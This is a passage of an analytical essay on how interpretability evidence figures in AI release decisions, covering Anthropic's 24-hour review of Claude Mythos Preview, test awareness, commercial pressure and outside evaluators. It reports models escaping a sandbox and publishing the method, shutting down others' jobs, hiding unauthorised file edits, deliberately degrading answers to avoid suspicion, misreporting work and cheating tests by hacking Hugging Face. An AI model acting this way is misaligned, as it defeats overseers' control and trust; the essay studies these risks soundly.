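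| Misaligned models caught | Probability after a clean result | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| 60% | 2.3% | 24% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 32% |

The top row is roughly how often an auditor with an NLA found the planted objective without training data to search. Finding the cause of a planted habit is a different task from flagging a misaligned model, so the comparison is loose. But at that rate, the company would learn almost nothing from a clean result.

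Nobody has a collection of naturally misaligned models on which to measure the 60% detection rate. Suppose researchers planted flaws in 20 models and the test caught 12. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 78%, which puts the probability of misalignment after a clean result between 3.4% and 1.3%. That range accounts for the small sample but not for the possibility that natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones, so the 60% is still a guess.

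An interpretability test's value also depends on how much it overlaps with other tests. The company's 5% estimate should already account for its behavioural results. If the interpretability test catches only models that would have failed a behavioural test anyway, it will miss nearly all the remaining misaligned models, and the probability will stay near 5%. To be useful, the test has to detect misalignment in models that behave well when people are watching.

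### The first 24 hours of Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic came close to using interpretability in a go/no-go decision about whether its own staff could use Claude Mythos Preview before any outside release. With earlier models, employees could start using a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. They could use it with agentic coding tools, which let a model run commands and change files with little supervision.

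Mythos Preview was improving so quickly in training that Anthropic worried about the damage a misaligned version could do inside the company's systems. For the first time, Anthropic held a new model back from those systems for 24 hours and gave access only to a small testing group. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel.

Anthropic reports that testers checked whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, whether it could evade safeguards, and how much reasoning it could do without writing anything down. They gave it a week's worth of real prompts from internal coding sessions and monitored the results. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

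The clearest use of the model's internals was in the automated behavioural audit, in which another AI system puts the model through many simulated situations. The team ran a larger audit than usual and a variant that used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated, as auditors had done with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The steered audit avoids much of the difficulty with labels and descriptions because it produces behaviour, which reviewers already know how to judge without accepting an account of what the model was thinking. They still have to believe that the steering suppressed test awareness without changing too much else.

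The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended release. The model refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure, and once told a user about a malicious system prompt instead of following it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. It was also better at reasoning without writing out its steps, which made it more plausible that it could think strategically without this appearing in its text.

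Research leaders reviewed a combined recommendation before lifting the block, and staff began using the model on 24 February. Anthropic later called the exercise a "coarse go/no-go check" on the most acute misalignment risks. Interpretability was part of the evidence the leaders consulted, but there is no sign that it was decisive. Anthropic does not say what the steered audit found on its own during those 24 hours, or which result would have kept the block in place.

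### What the review missed

The worst behaviour appeared later, as employees used and tested early versions of the model. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down every other user's similar jobs despite warnings to be careful.

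A few incidents involved concealment. In one, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then made sure the edits would not appear in the project's history. In another, it used a forbidden method to get the exact answer to an estimation problem, then wrote in its reasoning about making its final answer less accurate so that it would not look suspicious.

Anthropic admits it did not know how risky these early versions were when it first let staff use them. Its retrospective gives several reasons. The automated auditor had trouble imitating very long working sessions, where the worst behaviour tended to occur. A small group of testers couldn't reproduce the variety of tasks the whole company would later give the model, and a 24-hour limit encouraged people to look for blatant failures.

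Attempts to conceal rule-breaking were also rare, which made the problem worse. Anthropic estimates that they occur in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. By the earlier formula, testers would need at least 300,000 ordinary interactions for a 95% chance of seeing one. The entire alignment assessment took far longer than a day and generated tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted transcripts.

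The review mainly lacked realistic situations, which reading activations can't supply, so more interpretability might not have caught what the behavioural tests missed. When researchers later examined the concealment incidents, they found active features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion, but they already knew which transcripts to open. If no comparable session took place during the 24 hours, there were no such activations to read. The steered audit had the same limit, since suppressing test awareness doesn't turn a short simulated task into a day of real work.

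The incidents also show why even an accurate reading of a model's tendencies would not be enough to determine its risk. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Staff gave the model harder tasks and watched it less closely, so its rare mistakes did more damage.

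Anthropic changed the training several times in response, and the most severe incidents all involved versions from before some of the most effective changes. For future models, it plans to repeat the 24-hour review, rehearse it on an earlier version, and run more tests inside the tools employees use.

### Private test awareness in 29% of transcripts

For the final assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic also estimated how often the model suspected it was being tested without saying so. It found evidence of this in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. Anthropic considered this rate low enough to conclude, together with its other evidence, that it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations. It added that making tests realistic remained a problem.

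Anthropic did not say what rate would have been too high. It had not applied the method to earlier models, so it could not compare the figure with a trend. Checks on a similar measure for Claude Opus 4.6 support comparisons between conditions better than they support any single percentage.

Some arithmetic helps to show when 29% would be reassuring. Take the figure at face value and assume the worst about those transcripts, namely that the model hid all its bad behaviour in them. If test awareness has nothing to do with how tempting a situation is, the other 71% are a fair sample, and the true rate of bad behaviour is

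1 / 0.71 ≈ 1.4

times the rate that Anthropic observed. An error of that size would hardly change a release decision. Anthropic's judgement is reasonable on this assumption.

The assumption could easily be wrong, because a scenario that offers a dramatic chance to do harm is also more likely to look staged. Suppose only 200 of 1,000 test transcripts offer an opportunity for serious misbehaviour, and the model suspects a test in all 200 of them and in 90 others. The average is still 29%, but the tests provide no evidence of how the model would act if it believed the opportunity was real. A breakdown by scenario type would be much more useful to a decision-maker than the average.

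### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the general market largely because of its hacking ability, not because of the 29% or the reckless incidents. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. It solved all 35 challenges in the version of a public hacking benchmark that Anthropic used. In outside testing, it completed an attack on a simulated company network that no other leading model had completed and that would take an expert more than ten hours.

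These abilities are useful for defence because software maintainers can fix a flaw once they know about it. Anthropic therefore gave the model to a small number of organisations that maintain important software and restricted its use to cybersecurity work. It also warned them against using the model unmonitored where a reckless action could do serious harm.

The decision did not come from a written threshold. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it, and the July 2026 version of the policy still has no threshold for cyberattacks. Hacking ability determined the outcome without fitting any criterion in that policy, which weakens the theory that interpretability fails to affect releases because it fits no criterion.

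The hacking results were much easier to act on than the interpretability findings. Anyone with the software can check an exploit by running it. The harm from general release is easy to imagine, and limiting access to defenders reduces it. Anthropic's finding that the model often represented its forbidden actions as forbidden is open to dispute, and even people who accept it may disagree about what to do. They could change the training, monitor the model more closely, or decide that the behaviour is rare enough to tolerate.

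*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company said that this evidence, its rapid research progress and an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face had made stronger monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. It put monitors that can trigger a security response on every agentic use of Astra, including during training. Here too, the company responded to evidence of a capability, and the monitors it described read the model's written reasoning rather than its activations.

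### Internal evidence in later assessments

Anthropic's plans for interpretability were more ambitious than its thresholds suggest. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records a target from February for alignment assessments that use both interpretability and other techniques. Anthropic wanted interpretability to add meaningful signal beyond what behavioural methods could give alone. That is the right standard for a release decision because of the overlap problem.

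The company had high confidence in the other parts of the goal but only moderate confidence in this one. It also warned that applying interpretability to a new model could take too long to finish before the model's first release. Findings that arrive after the release can still affect safeguards or the next model's training, but not the release decision.

In October 2026 Anthropic retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. Anthropic (2026) reports in its current safety roadmap that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards include interpretability evidence. It had also tested its alignment arguments on intentionally misaligned models, though less extensively than planned. Anthropic does not state in the update whether interpretability had revealed anything that behavioural methods would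 have missed.

The risk assessments draw on a wider range of evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers experience with earlier models, how people use the model, monitoring during training, and abilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning without written text. Evidence about abilities can support a claim that a danger is absent in a way that a feature can't. For example, a model that is poor at keeping secrets is unlikely to carry out a long deception, whatever its goals. Anthropic concluded that the risk from misalignment was very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

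The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, rates alignment risk as low. Anthropic reports its work on internals in two parts of the alignment assessment. One examines what the model represents while it misbehaves, stops a task early or works for a grader. The other checks the assessment's reliability by measuring evaluation awareness and testing what happens when researchers suppress it. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also discusses internals as a check on reliability.

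So the later documents mainly use internal evidence to decide how far to trust other evidence. This is a more modest role than certifying a model as safe, but interpretability is better suited to it.

### When models recognise the tests

A defender of interpretability could argue that this role will soon be indispensable, because good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence as models get better at recognising tests. Anthropic reported significant rates of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and the models' output did not always mention it.

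The argument can be put in numbers by returning to the Bayesian example, but with a behavioural test this time. Suppose the test catches 80% of seriously misaligned models when they don't recognise it and 10% when they do (again, invented figures). If the chance of recognition is a, the test catches a share

s = 0.8(1 − a) + 0.1a

of misaligned models overall. With a at 29%, s is about 60%, the figure in the original example, and a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment from 5% to 2.3%. With a at 80%, s falls to 24%, and the same clean result lowers it only to 4.3%. The company would see identical behaviour in both cases. It would need the awareness measurement to know that its test had lost most of its value.

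For this use, interpretability only has to measure, reasonably accurately, how often the model recognises a test. Nobody has to prove that a dangerous goal is absent. The calculation may still be too optimistic, because the relevant a is the chance that a seriously misaligned model would recognise the test, and such a model might be more alert to tests than the one that researchers measured.

Capability tests are losing some of their value as well. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. By April, Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests. As developers become less able to argue that a model is incapable of serious harm, they have to rely more on safeguards and on evidence about how it tends to behave.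 In its policy, Anthropic also anticipates that a capable model might manipulate the evidence people use to assess it.

A model's written reasoning is less helpful than it used to be. Anthropic disclosed in the Mythos Preview card that it had been at risk of overestimating how reliably people could monitor a model by reading its reasoning. This strengthens the case for looking inside the model, though researchers still need a way to check what they find there.

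The counterargument is right that internal evidence is increasingly needed, but that does not make it reliable. The known uses also still depend on behavioural tests, since an awareness reading affects how much an auditor trusts a test, and steering changes the conditions under which the auditor runs it. A company could make awareness a go/no-go criterion by stating in advance that if it exceeds a certain rate in the most important scenarios, behavioural results will not count towards release until the company has built more realistic tests. OpenAI already has a comparable rule for sandbagging, under which it can assume a higher capability than the tests showed. To set a similar rule for awareness, a company would first need a measure whose percentages are comparable across models, and Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview reported a figure for only one model.

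## Commercial pressure to ship

Even a good measure of test awareness would affect a launch decision only if the company were willing to postpone the launch because of it. According to the commercial explanation for the gap, companies seldom are, because delay costs revenue and lets competitors catch up. An ambiguous finding about a model's internals can delay a launch but won't bring one forward, so a company that reasons this way has little motive to wait for such findings or to fund the work that would make them clearer.

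Delaying a release can cost a lab a lot of revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion, not counting what its sales partners keep, according to Newcomer's *Competing ARR Estimates & Fuzzy Valuation Math in the Spotlight*. If a new model would raise that by 10% (an invented figure), each week of delay would cost about $96 million. Delay also shortens a lab's technical lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that the strongest open model was at least four months behind the best closed ones, and probably six. Four weeks of extra auditing would use up about 15% of a six-month lead. OpenAI and Anthropic also face their closest competition from each other.

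Commercial pressure could limit the use of interpretability research in production decisions by leaving too little time or money for analysis, or by making companies unwilling to act on the results. The difference matters because a longer testing period would not change the decision of a company that was already set on launching.

### Two months between models

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and had GPT-5.6 ready by late June, according to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Anthropic went from Claude Mythos Preview in April to Claude Fable 5 in June. Under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, which is nearly half of a two-month interval between models.

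Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often have just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expects this to get worse. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

But SecureBio was measuring a capability, and companies do use that kind of evidence in release decisions. Much the same happened with GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a general jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, as the newsletter Transformer reported in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Haste also shortens behavioural testing,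 so it can't alone explain why companies rely on evidence from a model's behaviour rather than its internals.

Commercial pressure to ship could explain why the use of interpretability in production decisions lagged behind the research if interpretability took longer. Some methods are slow, as Anthropic has warned, but probes and steering vectors are much quicker. Anthropic fitted an audit that used steering into its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

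Delays that happen for other reasons offer a rough test of whether companies lack only the time to study their models' internals. In June, government intervention took Fable off the market after Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak, and the White House told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The companies could have used these weeks to finish studying the models' internals. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* instead describes an effort by Anthropic and the White House to agree on how to measure the severity of jailbreaks. This is weak evidence, because a company could study internals without announcing it. Anthropic's pause, announced on 30 November, will be a better test if it lasts, because Anthropic can decide how to use the time.

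### What interpretability costs beside a week's delay

Companies rarely disclose their interpretability budgets, but the available prices are low by their standards. The main training stage of the Gemma NLA cost under $2,000 in processor time. The interpretability company Goodfire charges business customers $1,000 a month per user for its research platform, Silico. Projects staffed by Goodfire's own researchers can cost seven figures, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. In the revenue example above, a $5 million project would cost as much as a nine-hour delay.

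Investors have also put large sums into the field. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 (SVDaily, *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A*, 2025). Ten months later it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to the text of SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), whose headline gives a lower figure.

A senior OpenAI manager proposed buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that the Chinese technology site IT之家 relays in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. The talks took place in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was investigating security incidents caused by its models. Goodfire's managers thought the company would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers. The account rests on unnamed sources. If it is right, the security incidents made OpenAI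 want interpretability more, which is also a form of commercial pressure.

Staff numbers are harder to estimate. Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, repeats a documentary's count of more than 20,000 people working on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focused on AI safety. The safety figure looks too low, given that over 600 people attended a single interpretability workshop in 2025, though many presumably had other main interests. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That amount isn't broken down by research area, so it doesn't show whether interpretability is short of money. On the available evidence, a lack of money is the least convincing version of the commercial explanation.

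### Willingness to hear bad news

Most of the evidence that companies don't want to act concerns OpenAI. In July 2026, its agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The New York Times later reported that the company had ignored security concerns staff raised months earlier. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that company emails showed executives asking for faster testing.

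Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports conflicting accounts of why. Tomek Korbak said the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had invited to investigate an incident, although talking to METR was his job. Mikita Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Jasmine Wang said the company objected that she had opened an executive's email, using access that it had given her and that she had asked it to remove. OpenAI replied that all three had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns.

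The three had also objected to a change in OpenAI's model design that lets a model compute for longer before it writes each token of its reasoning. The change seems to make models more capable, but it may also make their reasoning harder to follow. If so, OpenAI gave up some ability to oversee its models for better performance, as the commercial explanation predicts. But the change also makes activations more valuable, because less of the reasoning appears as text.

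Nobody in these episodes suppressed a finding from a model's internals. The episodes make it plausible, but do not show, that a company would resist an unwelcome finding. Companies have also accepted large commercial losses, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview from general sale. Companies are therefore sometimes willing to delay, and their willingness may depend on how clear the danger is.

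### Evaluators' funding and access

Outside evaluators could act on findings that a developer would rather ignore if they had access to the model's internals and didn't depend on the developer. At present, they depend heavily on developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets free computing power and access to unreleased models, and it has disclosed that these give it a reason to keep relations cordial. Anthropic pays Accenture directly to place evaluators inside the company, and the two firms already run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's tools. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

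OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls them good choices but argues the terms fall short of the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

| Evaluator and developer | Access | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Reporting standards not yet settled |
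| METR on Claude Opus 5.5 | Unpaid evaluation of the model's ability to speed up AI research | A summary that Anthropic could edit and METR approved |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Model checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports, with confidential evidence open to redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal signals during training | Results go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published later |

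Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, whereas SecureBio had a few days. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a conclusion merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction limits its findings.

Only Goodfire's agreement clearly covers model internals. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own platform to watch training runs and trace unexpected behaviour. Goodfire hopes to sell the same technology to other developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that this works. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, owns a small stake in Goodfire, which it bought for $1 million in 2025.

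OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a commitment to the White House. On 29 September, the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all three. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* does not mention access to a model's internals in its description of these four measures. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories did not settle on a common auditor or testing method, so a company could satisfy the accord with an auditor who never examines its models' activations.

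In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board review by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord also has no enforcement mechanism. Companies kept their 2023 commitments to the White House unevenly. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored their public conduct against those commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The government also has a voluntary framework for testing models before release, but Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish it, so outsiders can't check whether it covers models' internals.

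### A sparse autoencoder in production at Rakuten

Commercial pressure also favours interpretability. Probes made Anthropic's safeguards much cheaper to run, and other companies now buy interpretability as a service. The best-documented sale is to Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that, unlike Google and Anthropic, uses SAEs in live safeguards.

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages before its AI agents processed them further. For privacy reasons, it couldn't train the detector on real customers' details, so the detector had to learn from synthetic messages and then work on real ones in Japanese and English. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, written with Rakuten staff, describes how the team passed messages through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that runs alongside the main one. The team trained a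 sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on a middle layer, then trained classifiers on those features and on the original activations to compare them.

The SAE classifiers lost less accuracy than the others when moved from synthetic to real messages, and Rakuten deployed them. Their smaller loss contradicts earlier results from Kantamneni and colleagues and from Smith and colleagues. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including a bigger change between training and real data, a smaller dictionary, and the need to label individual tokens rather than whole prompts. Llama is also weak in Japanese, and the SAE did not beat the ordinary probe on English text alone.

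The SAE classifier compared less well with a simpler method. The team had also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model even cheaper than Llama. DeBERTa matched the SAE classifier at finding the exact boundaries of personal details and beat it when a partial match was enough. Goodfire acknowledges this and says some customers should choose fine-tuning. But it argues that once a company runs the side model, it can add more probes at almost no cost without affecting the existing ones.

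The marketing version, Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, omits the fine-tuned model and claims "best-in-class recall". It also puts the saving over a large language model doing the same job at 15 to 500 times, while the research post puts it at 10 to 500. The deployment seems real, since Rakuten staff are named on the research, but its importance is easy to exaggerate. The activations come from the side model, not the one that answers Rakuten's customers, so the system is a cheap way to classify text and reveals nothing about what the main model is doing.

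In 2024, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a public interface for adjusting a model's features. It now carries a February 2026 notice that the interface and its API are deprecated, with no reason given. Goodfire raised $150 million that month, so it probably had the money to keep a demonstration running. It may have had a better product to maintain, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that sparse autoencoders failed commercially.

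Goodfire's later work leans towards simpler tools. According to the notes for a Latent Space podcast interview with its staff, SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detecting hallucination, harmful intent and even personal information. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) presented probes as the company's way of catching models that cheat on their tasks. So although Goodfire has strong reasons to promote SAEs, it seems to choose between SAEs and probes case by case.

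### The same pressure, different methods

Commercial pressure on Anthropic as a whole can't explain why it used interpretability tools in different ways. In 2026, while facing the same competitors and investors, the company put probes into live safeguards, used SAE features to monitor a training run, and gave its auditors NLAs.

The commercial explanation is more plausible if pressure varies with the decision, and is greatest just before a launch and weaker during research and training. Companies have made the most use of findings that help them ship. A probe that blocks requests for cyberattacks helps a company release a model it would otherwise have to withhold, as with Fable 5. Tracing the unexpected Russian replies to bad training data helped fix a fault in a product. The release decision is the only one in which no finding is known to have been decisive, and there a finding's main effect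 would be to stop a launch.

Commercial pressure doesn't explain the choice between methods for a single decision, because SAE features would delay a launch no more than probes would. Performance explains these choices, since probes did better in Google's tests and the SAE did better in Rakuten's.

### How sure a company has to be

Pressure could still matter by raising the standard of proof. Suppose that delaying a launch costs a company D, that releasing a misaligned model would cost it H, and that the delay would be long enough to fix the problem. The company saves money by waiting only if the probability of misalignment, p, satisfies

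p > D / H

With the invented loss of $96 million a week and an H of $5 billion, a three-week delay is worthwhile if p is above 5.8%, and a four-week delay if p is above 7.7%. In the earlier example, an alarm from a test that catches 15% of misaligned models raised the probability from 5% to 7.3%, which would justify a three-week delay but not a four-week one. An alarm from a test that catches 60% raised it to 24%, which would justify either. As delays become more expensive, weak evidence therefore stops justifying them before strong evidence does, and interpretability evidence is often weak.

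H includes only the harm that the company expects to pay for. If the public would bear most of the damage, the company will demand more certainty than the public would want. Greater legal liability would lower the threshold.

AI companies may require stronger interpretability evidence when acting on it would cost them more. Anthropic sometimes acted on SAE features during training, but no comparable reading is known to have delayed a launch. This difference could also arise because people could check the flagged training transcripts themselves, whereas a release decision may depend on behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

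Outsiders seldom see the records they would need to tell whether a company discounted an internal finding because of commercial pressure or because it doubted the evidence. They would have to compare behavioural results and internal findings that were about equally reliable and pointed to similar harm, and check whether the company asked for more confirmation of the one that would delay the launch. It would be even stronger evidence of commercial pressure if the company changed the evidence it required as the launch date approached. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire could produce such cases, because researchers will be reading model internals while OpenAI can still stop or alter a training run. Outsiders will learn from it only if Goodfire publishes both the warnings OpenAI acted on and those it chose not to act on.
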